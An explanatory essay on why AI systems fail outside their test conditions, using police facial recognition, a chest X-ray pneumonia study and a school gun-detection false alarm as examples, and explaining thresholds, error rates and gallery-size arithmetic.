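# How AI systems fail outside their test conditions, with police facial recognition as the example

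## What is a brittle AI system, and how does a face search produce a name?

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, unknowingly bought a stolen car in a grocery store parking lot. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale, but he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

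Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces to confirm or find out who somebody is. Work on it began in the 1960s, when a person had to mark the corners of the eyes and other points by hand before a computer could measure the distances between them. Current systems use neural networks, programs that learn to tell faces apart by training on large numbers of example pictures. They are used to unlock phones, check passports at airport gates, and help police put a name to an unknown face. They work very well on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that searches the UK's Police National Database, and the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches of about 180,000 photographs.

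### Brittleness, inaccuracy and bias

A brittle AI system tends to perform well under familiar conditions and fail abruptly or strangely under others. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers trained or tested the system on and the data it receives in use.

Every face recognition system makes mistakes, but that alone does not make it brittle. Users can work with an error rate that is known and stable. At one setting of the software in the National Physical Laboratory's test, 2.7 percent of searches for people who were not in the database still returned someone. A police force that knows this figure and searches with pictures like those in the test can work out how much checking a result needs.

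Bias means that some groups bear more of the errors than others. The same 2.7 percent was an average across groups, with rates of 0.04 percent for searches with White faces, 4.0 percent with Asian faces and 5.5 percent with Black faces. This is a serious defect, but a tester can measure it group by group before anyone uses the system. With a brittle system, the measured rates, overall or by group, stop holding once the pictures change, and there may be no outward sign of this.

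The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public benchmarks of face recognition. In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Grother (2026) uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, expression, sharpness and resolution within which recognition works. A picture outside the envelope often scores badly and matches nobody, but Grother also shows that the algorithm can give a high score to two different people when one picture measures only 32 by 24 pixels. He labels this "anomalous behaviour" and recommends keeping such pictures out of the networks. A user who has set the software to be strict, based on tests with good photographs, can therefore still get false matches from poor ones.

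Face recognition can now handle a wider range of pictures than it once could. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures. Algorithms from about 2023 found it from a photograph in which he had turned 60 degrees away from the camera, and those from 2026 found it from a full profile. Whether face recognition is brittle therefore depends on the system, its date and the kind of picture, and the user may not know in advance which kinds will make it fail.

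### From a picture to a name

Most police face searches start after a crime, with a stored image. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one such search from the court papers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested over a theft.

The search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. In the Williams case, a surveillance camera recorded the thief, and the three stills taken from the video had few pixels on the face. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of American police chiefs, recommends that a person check whether a picture is suitable before it is searched. Someone rated the image in this case "poor", but it was still entered into the system.

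The software then has to find the face in the picture and align it, by locating the eyes and then rotating, scaling and cropping the image so that they sit in a standard position. Errors can occur at this stage, before any comparison. The National Physical Laboratory marked the eyes by hand in 28 of its probe images because the first result looked odd. In some of these the software had failed to find the eyes, and in others a small face in the background had caused a false recognition.

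A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The list commonly has several hundred numbers, and none of them measures a simple feature such as the width of a nose. During training, developers adjust the network until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. They can only do this with the photographs they have, so the network may produce similar lists for different people when it is given a kind of picture that was absent from the training data.

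Next comes the comparison with the gallery, the database of named photographs. The Michigan gallery in the Williams case held about 49 million images, among them current and expired driving licence photographs and arrest photographs from across the state. Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how alike two embeddings are. Developers often use cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For a probe p and a gallery photograph g with three numbers each, the formula is

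cos(p, g) = (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃) / (|p| × |g|)

where |p| is the length of the arrow, the square root of p₁² + p₂² + p₃². The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and negative for arrows that point away from each other.

Suppose the probe's embedding is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and the gallery holds three photographs:

| Photograph | Embedding | Sum of products | Length | Cosine similarity |
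|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| B | (4, 2, 3) | 8 + 2 + 6 = 16 | 5.39 | 16 / (3 × 5.39) = 0.99 |
| C | (−1, 2, 2) | −2 + 2 + 4 = 4 | 3 | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

The software ranks B first, then A, then C. B's arrow is much longer than the probe's, but only direction counts. The system reports only candidates that score at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the search returns B alone, and with 0.85 it returns B and A.

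If B is the person in the probe image but B's photograph is no longer in the gallery, A becomes the best match, still with a score of 0.89. With the threshold at 0.95, the search correctly returns nothing. With the threshold at 0.85, or with no threshold, it returns A at the top of the list, and nothing in the result indicates that the right person is missing.

### What a score means

The score of 0.89 in the toy example is the cosine of an angle, not an 89 percent chance that the two pictures show one person. Some developers use other scales. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office came close to mistaking a score for a probability when reporters asked about the 85 percent in Richardson's case. In a statement in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the office called the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the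 patterns are".

Grother compares three algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's 2024 algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72, and Paravision's 2025 algorithm scored it at 0.4118. Both scores indicated strong matches. NEC's 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match the photographs.

Interpreting a score requires knowing how often photographs of two different people reach it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. For Idemia's and Paravision's scores it was below one in two million, while for NEC's it was about one in 500. These rates come from tests on large sets of photographs, so they apply to a police search only to the extent that the police picture resembles the test pictures. Even then, the rate describes a single comparison. A search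 compares the police picture with every photograph in the gallery, so the chance of at least one false match grows with the size of the gallery. A judge can learn very little from an "85 percent match" reported without the algorithm, false match rate or gallery size.

### The candidate list and the person who reads it

Police software can return a fixed number of top-ranked candidates whatever their scores, as a web search does. NIST (2019) calls this investigation and writes it as T = 0, where T is the score threshold. The software can instead return only the candidates who score above a threshold, and there may be none. NIST calls this identification (T > 0). In both cases, the result is called the candidate list.

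In investigation mode, the software always returns candidates. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100 percent. The software is deliberately designed this way so that investigators don't miss a suspect whose poor picture scored low, and people are left to reject the wrong candidates. When a search does use a threshold, the user sets it and can change it. In Grother's outline of a search with the product of Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and an optional second search at 42 returns two leads.

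The Williams search used two recognition engines, each of which returned 243 candidates from a gallery of 49 million photographs. An expired licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. The different results for two photographs of the same man suggest that the ranking depended a good deal on the particular picture. The state police analyst who reviewed the candidates nevertheless found "several features that were consistent" between the probe and Williams's photograph, and chose him.

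The chiefs' association calls this human review "arguably the most important" step. In Britain, according to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator reviews the list and passes any match to an investigating officer, who makes further checks. The match is an investigative lead, which means it justifies further enquiry but does not itself establish identity or grounds for arrest.

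The name comes from a record, not from the face. Once the software has picked out a photograph, somebody opens the record it belongs to and reads the name that a licensing office or a custody sergeant once typed in. Whether that name is correct has no effect on the match. Grother describes a gallery search as associating images with "arbitrary metadata", and his examples of labels include "Bob on LinkedIn" and "unknown seen London 2005-07-07".

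### Verification, identification and the error rates

Unlocking a phone is one-to-one verification, in which the software makes one comparison to test the user's claim to be the owner. A police search is one-to-many identification. The software has no claimed identity to test, so it looks for the best match among many photographs. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most one-to-many algorithms make a one-to-one comparison with each gallery photograph, sort the scores and apply the threshold. A significant minority work differently, and some of these adjust their scores so that the size of the gallery matters less.

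A search is mated if the person in the probe image is in the gallery, and non-mated if not. In a laboratory the testers know which is which. A detective generally does not, and this matters because the two kinds of search can go wrong in different ways. Testers therefore report two rates:

- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

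The false match rate counts comparisons, while FPIR counts whole searches. A system can have a tiny false match rate and still a sizeable FPIR if the gallery is large. Both rates also depend on the threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory's figures make plain. It ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against its 180,000 photographs:

| Threshold | Non-mated searches that return somebody (FPIR) | Mated searches that return the right person (TPIR) |
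|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds less than one percentage point of right answers, but it raises the share of non-mated searches that return an innocent person from about one in 37 to about one in three. At 0.90 the software returned no innocent people, but it missed about 8 percent of the people it should have found. A single accuracy figure hides the increase in innocent people returned, because "99 percent accurate" fairly describes the TPIR at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Most of the probe pictures in this test were good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold for images of other quality.

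### How police use it

Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored image after an event, as in the Williams case. All police forces in England and Wales use it. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports 25,000 searches a month against 19 million police photographs. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that 221 agencies can use Florida's shared system, FACESNXT, which covers about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs.

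In officer-initiated use (called "operator initiated" in the British guide), an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and uses a phone app to search for a match. Because the person is present, the officer can take another picture if the first is bad.

Live facial recognition scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist, a gallery that police draw up for the occasion. Nearly everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist, so nearly every search is non-mated, and the system is unusable without a threshold. At the threshold the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, the guide gives an 89 percent chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, it gives at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of flagging someone who is not on it. The system alerts a nearby officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

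### Three ways to a wrong name

Misattribution means attaching the wrong person's name to a face, or identifying the face correctly but linking that person to an act they did not commit. These errors can happen at different points in the process, and a better algorithm helps with only some of them.

The software may match the wrong face. This happened to Williams and, judging by his time cards, to Richardson. It also happened to Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer whom Thames Valley Police arrested in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away. Eastern Eye reports that his photograph was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021. These errors are false positives, as defined in the tables above, and people usually have them in mind when they argue about accuracy.

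A search can also match the right face to a record that carries a false identity. If a man gives his cousin's name when police book him, his photograph goes into the gallery under that name, and a later search that correctly recognises him will send officers to the cousin. Grother finds signs of such records in NIST's tests on 12 million mugshots, where some very high scores between supposedly different people occur because one person appears under two identities. The test then counts a correct match as an error. People can exploit passports more deliberately by using software to blend two portraits into one picture that resembles both people. One of them applies for a passport with the picture, and the other travels on it under the applicant's name.

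Finally, the search may correctly identify the person in a photograph who did not commit the crime. The Florida Trib describes the case of a Jacksonville supermarket manager it calls Nick. In May 2025, an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl on a dating app received explicit messages and two photographs of a man. Investigators ran a face search on the photographs and correctly identified Nick, but another man had taken the pictures from the internet and sent them as his own. Officers arrested Nick six days after the conversation ended, and The Florida Trib found no evidence that they had first sought the account information behind the profile. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

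McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police who treat candidate results as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. In Nick's case the software made no error, because his was a mated search that returned the right man. The search would count towards the TPIR as a success, and a perfect algorithm would have produced the same name.

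## Why do systems that pass their tests fail strangely elsewhere?

When a model is at fault, unlike in Nick's case, its developers have often had no warning because it did well in their tests. The usual way of testing models explains much of this.

Developers randomly divide a large set of examples into two parts, then train the model on one and test it on the other. The test exposes overfitting, where a model handles its training examples well but similar new ones badly. But because the division is random, both parts come from the same cameras, places and years, and any quirk in the training data is also in the test data. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A high score is good evidence that the model can handle more data of the same kind, but weak evidence that it can handle data that differ systematically, which researchers call out-of-distribution.

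Four overlapping explanations recur in research on these failures: distribution shift, shortcut learning, underspecification and confident answers to unfamiliar inputs. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argue that shortcut learning is involved in most of them and also contributes to bias towards majority groups. They hope that a single method of detecting shortcuts could therefore help with several problems, but their paper only sets out a roadmap towards such a method.

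### Distribution shift

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. It then repeats this with other examples. The rarer a kind of example is in the training data, the less correction it produces. Kinds that are absent produce none, so the network's answers to them depend entirely on what it learned from other examples, and may be right, slightly wrong or absurd.

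Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect on software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. They trained one model on NIH scans, another on Mount Sinai scans and a third on both, then tested each on new scans from its own source and from elsewhere.

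They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Training scans | AUC on new scans from the same source | AUC on scans from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
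| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models both did significantly worse on each other's scans. They also scored a little lower on the Indiana scans, but that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

The hospitals differed in several ways. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. At least three quarters of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines. The three sources also identified pneumonia differently. Curators labelled the Indiana scans by hand from the radiologists' reports, while two different programs read the reports for NIH and Mount Sinai. Some of the drop may therefore come from inconsistent labels rather than the model's reading of the X-rays. A hospital that bought the software would have trouble telling these causes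 apart, and would get the lower performance either way.

An AUC of 0.717 is still well above guessing. Distribution shift often causes this kind of ordinary loss of accuracy, and a blurred or dark probe image can do the same in a face search. Sudden and strange failures are more likely when the model has learned the wrong thing from the start.

### Shortcut learning

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined scans, much better than either of the others. But when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital's scans separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital alone. A developer who had only the combined score would wrongly conclude that more varied data had made the model better at detecting pneumonia.

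The likely explanation is that the model had learned to recognise the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's scans and only 1.2 percent of NIH's. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would therefore do well on the pooled data, and the reason is a matter of arithmetic. About 91 percent of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose someone picks one scan of each type at random:

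- In about 73 percent of pairs, the pneumonia scan is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- In about 25 percent, both scans are from the same hospital, and the rule can only toss a coin.
- In about 2 percent, the rule ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUC is then 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test scans and it scored 0.861, higher than both models trained on data from a single hospital.

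A model can use this trick only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do so, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. It recognized the hospital partly from the labels that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right.

That experiment shows only that the cue was available. To test whether pneumonia models use it, the researchers assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every group had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the model scored higher on new scans from those two hospitals but not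 on scans from Indiana. Since the groups were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that the models used the difference between hospitals.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so the network could use grass as a sign of a cow, and nothing in the training penalised it for doing so.

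Animals do this too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to get through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The walls were subtly different colours, and the researchers first thought the rats were telling the colours apart, which surprised them because rats have poor colour vision. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the walls apart.

### Underspecification

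Choosing the model with the best test score does not prevent shortcuts if several rules get the same score.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the difficulty with simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A model could therefore separate the two by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location, and an ordinary test with similar pictures cannot reveal which rule it has learned. Only a test that deliberately changes the size or location of the objects can do that:

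| Rule | Ordinary test | Location varied | Size varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Works | Works | Works |
| Number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |
| Location | Works | Fails | Works |

People would normally go by shape. When the researchers trained a standard three-layer network on the pictures, it learned to go by location instead. It did very well on the ordinary test, but did no better than random guessing when they put the objects in new places. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in this way. The type of network determined which rule the model learned, even though the training pictures and the ordinary test were the same for both.

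D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A task is underspecified when the training data and the test don't determine which of several models the developer will get. Those models can score equally on the test and still behave differently in use. Two training runs with the same design and data can produce different models, because training normally starts from random weights.

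Two facial recognition products with the same benchmark score may perform quite differently on the buyer's own cameras. A supplier may also retrain a product, find that its score has not changed and release it as a routine update, although it now fails on different pictures. Buyers can detect these differences only by testing each version under the conditions in which they will use it.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

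A person who sees an unfamiliar object can say that they don't know what it is. Many image classifiers have no such option. They calculate a raw score for each category they were trained on and convert the scores into percentages that must add up to 100. The usual formula, called softmax, is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where zᵢ is the raw score for category i, n is the number of categories and e is about 2.718.

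Suppose a classifier can label pictures only as guns, phones or umbrellas, and one picture gets raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each number by that total gives an output of 84 percent gun, 11 percent phone and 4 percent umbrella. If a second picture resembles none of the three and gets raw scores of −7, −9 and −10, the output is still 84 percent gun, 11 percent phone and 4 percent umbrella, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

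Developers can add a category for "none of these" or reject pictures with low raw scores. This helps, but they still have to choose examples of what does not belong, and the possible examples are endless. A face search has the same problem when the person is not in the gallery, and a threshold does not stop every unsuitable picture, as Grother's tiny image showed.

Percentages can also mislead when the input is only somewhat unfamiliar, as in the chest X-ray study. Zech and colleagues checked whether each model was calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of the patients given a 30 percent risk really have the disease, and likewise for other values. On a graph of actual risk against predicted risk, a calibrated model has a slope of 1. The Mount Sinai model had a slope of 0.047 on NIH scans, so large differences in its predictions corresponded to very small differences in actual risk. The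 NIH model had the opposite fault at Mount Sinai, with a slope of 10.4. Much of this miscalibration probably comes from the difference in how common pneumonia was at the two hospitals.

The Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.717 on those same NIH scans, so it could still rank patients usefully even though its percentages meant almost nothing. Similarly, when a police officer receives a ranked list with a percentage beside each name, the ranking may be useful even if the percentages are not.

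### Why the errors look bizarre

We can safely assume that someone who recognises cows in a field will also recognise one on a beach, because they know what a cow is and rely little on the grass to identify it. We naturally assume the same of software, which is why its failures surprise us.

Geirhos and colleagues give several examples of how wrong the assumption can be. One network described a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a "herd of grazing sheep". Standard networks also relied heavily on texture and largely ignored overall shape. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, the networks classified it as an elephant, even though the cat's outline was still clearly visible.

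In ordinary photographs, skin texture alone is often enough to identify an elephant. The network had learned to classify elephants by this real property alone, as if it were the whole definition. Context also affects people, who recognise an object faster where they expect to see it, but they cope much better than networks when the context is missing.

Networks can also pick up cues in an image that are too fine for people to see easily, if at all. This helps explain why someone can change a network's answer by deliberately altering a picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person. Such attacks are a problem in themselves, but they are also evidence about ordinary failures, because they show that the boundary between two answers can lie very close to a normal picture.

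People judge how hard a picture is for software by how hard it is for them. A reviewer will be suspicious of a result from a dark or cluttered image and may trust one from an image that looks clear. If the software depends on features the reviewer cannot see, that judgement is a poor guide to where the software will go wrong. Geirhos and colleagues rightly add that a model need not always imitate people. In medicine, for example, doctors might want software that notices things they miss, but then they need a way other than their own intuition to tell a discovery from a shortcut.

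### A bag of Doritos in Baltimore County

A case at a Maryland high school, which involved no face recognition, shows how an error of this kind can end with armed police. In 2023, Baltimore County Public Schools began to use Omnilert Gun Detect, software that examines footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Sun that the product had spotted guns on countless occasions but had yet to be proven on a live campus with an active shooter (*Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI*, 2023).

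On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating Doritos and waiting for a lift home after football practice. The software flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the alert was based on "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", The Banner reports, though most headlines attributed it to the bag. Allen was holding something that extended slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object's reflective properties played a part. Allen's description fits the inspector general's finding. "It was two hands and one finger out," he said, as quoted in Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution for School* (2025).

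These details suggest that the model may have learned how people hold guns as well as what guns look like. That cue would work in most pictures, as grass does for recognizing cows, but it would fail when someone holds a snack the same way. The inspector general's description is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

#### What the reviewers did

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert's monitoring staff checked the image first, thought it could show a gun, and forwarded it at 7:04 pm. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police. By 7:06 pm, two school safety managers and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, which should have ended the matter under the district's procedure.

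The school's principal, Kate Smith, had also received the alert, though only for her information. She opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She did not see that the alert had been cancelled. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. At 7:17 pm she reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.

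The first officer arrived at 7:23 pm in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description did not indicate that the source was software or that three people had already rejected its result. The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that at least six police cars came, that many of the officers had drawn their guns, and that they made all four students kneel before handcuffing and searching them. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that the lawsuit also alleges the officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these allegations.

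#### Did the software fail?

Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*), and the school superintendent agreed. This defence has some merit. The company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and a detector set up this way will produce many false alarms by design. Omnilert's own staff looked at the picture and also thought the object could be a gun, so the mistake was less absurd than "Doritos mistaken for gun" makes it sound. But the software had already flagged the object, which may have influenced them.

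The software still raised many false alarms. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects led to alerts at the schools, and fewer than four required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99 percent of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general did, since some alerts were for replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look.

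The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90 percent probability that Allen had a gun. Unless this alert was very different from the thousands of others, the real chance was probably lower, since so few alerts turned out to need the police. Anyone who received that figure without the record of earlier alerts would have had good reason to be frightened.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which, according to The Banner, looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. This is a weaker assurance than it seems, because the X-ray models apparently detected which hospital a scan came from without being given that information. Ruling out a difference between groups would require comparing the software's false alarm rates for each group. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have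 alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which no examination of the software could answer.

The same product faces the opposite complaint in Nashville. A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. The lawsuit argues that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit the software. If that is right, Omnilert could not solve both problems by changing the threshold, because a change that reduced false alarms over snacks would also cause the software to miss more guns.

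### Will more data cure the problem?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that brittleness makes such systems unfit for safety-critical uses, where a mistake can injure or kill someone. One reason is that the world keeps producing situations that no training set contains. A person in a new situation can fall back on general knowledge, such as that teenagers eat after football practice, but a model that has only learned patterns from examples cannot be relied on to do this. Nobody can list these situations in advance, so no test can cover them all.

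Her opponents reply that this problem is temporary, and that developers should train larger models on much broader data until very little is unfamiliar to them. For example, a network trained on images of cows on beaches, in barns and on lorries can no longer rely on grass to recognise a cow.

There is good evidence for the reply. The X-ray and cow examples come from networks from 2020 or earlier, and a current model may not fail on the same pictures. Face recognition has improved a lot in the same period, as Grother's searches for his own portrait show. The X-ray study also offers some support. The model trained on two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on one hospital each. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the broader data seem to have helped, or at least done no harm.

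But the two-hospital model also had the largest gap between its own test score and its score in Indiana. The extra data probably improved the model somewhat, but it certainly made the model look much better than it was. Adding a hospital where pneumonia was common created a shortcut that neither hospital's data contained alone. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that making a dataset orders of magnitude larger does not eliminate shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic patterns of their own.

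Broader data also help least with rare events, which often matter most in safety and policing. Developers can collect millions of pictures of cows, but few recordings of school shootings from the angle of a particular corridor camera. Omnilert had none from its own customers when Baltimore County signed the contract. Staged footage can fill some of the gap, but a system trained on it may fail if real attackers don't look like the actors, which is another case of distribution shift.

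The optimists are probably right that failures will become rarer, and Cummings is right that this alone does not make a system safe to depend on. Whether it is fit for use depends on what happens when it is wrong. Her argument is very strong for a driverless car at speed, which may leave nobody time to correct a mistake. It is weaker for software that only makes suggestions for a person to check, provided that the person has time, can see the evidence and can stop what follows. In Baltimore County, the people checking had the time and the evidence, and they recognised the mistake in two minutes. They cancelled the alert but could not stop what followed, as the original picture was still on the principal's phone.

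## Why does a face search name an innocent lookalike?

The Baltimore County software apparently misread a picture. But a face search can name an innocent person even when the software reads the picture as well as it did in its tests, because the person police are looking for may not be in the gallery.

According to Grother, a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the picture is reasonably good and hasn't been manipulated, and the gallery contains a photograph of the person that isn't too old. An investigator can check the software and the picture, but nobody can know whether the gallery includes the person in the picture until that person has been identified.

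If the thief is not in the gallery, a search without a threshold still ranks somebody else first. Even with a threshold, the result does not show whether the thief is in the gallery. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, know of no standard way to determine whether a person is in the gallery, and they warn that police systems may return a top candidate without any check. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?*, observe that false arrests arise when the person is not in the gallery, but that most studies assume the person is.

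### The arithmetic of a large gallery

A threshold removes weak candidates, but every photograph in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to get past it. Suppose a search is non-mated, the false match rate is f and the gallery holds N photographs. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. Two comparisons both avoid one with probability (1 − f) × (1 − f), and all N avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

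FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The expected number of false matches is N × f. When that number is small, it almost equals the FPIR, and NIST uses it to approximate the FPIR at high thresholds.

With a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

| Photographs in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
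| 19 million | 19 | Almost 100% |

The second gallery is the size of the one in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, and the third is the size of the British police collection. A false match rate of one in a million, which would be excellent for unlocking a phone, gives about 19 false matches per search of 19 million photographs, and the chance of getting none is roughly one in 180 million. To reduce the chance of any false match in a search to 1 percent, police would need a threshold that only about one in 1.9 billion comparisons between different people could pass. A threshold that strict would also exclude many true matches, especially from poor pictures.

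The formula applies to non-mated searches, but strangers can pass the threshold in a mated search too. The right person then appears on the list with several others, and a reviewer has to choose among them.

### How far reality departs from the formula

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, that f is the same for everyone and that the threshold stays fixed, none of which is quite true. Every comparison uses the same probe image, so a face or picture that resembles one stranger may well resemble many. False match rates differ between people and between groups. Users also lower the threshold when a search returns nothing, as in Grother's outline of a Clearview search, and this raises f for every photograph in the gallery.

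Recent figures still seem to confirm the N × f formula. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined the live system that Essex Police has used. At a threshold of 55, it gives a false alert rate of about 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 photographs and about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000. The rate rises tenfold when the watchlist is ten times as large, as the formula predicts. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* presents both rates as results of the evaluation.

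But the laboratory calculated the two published rates without running either watchlist. It ran a larger one, of about 180,000 photographs, measured a rate of 0.17 percent, and divided this by 10 and by 100. The published rates cannot be evidence for the formula because they assume it is right.

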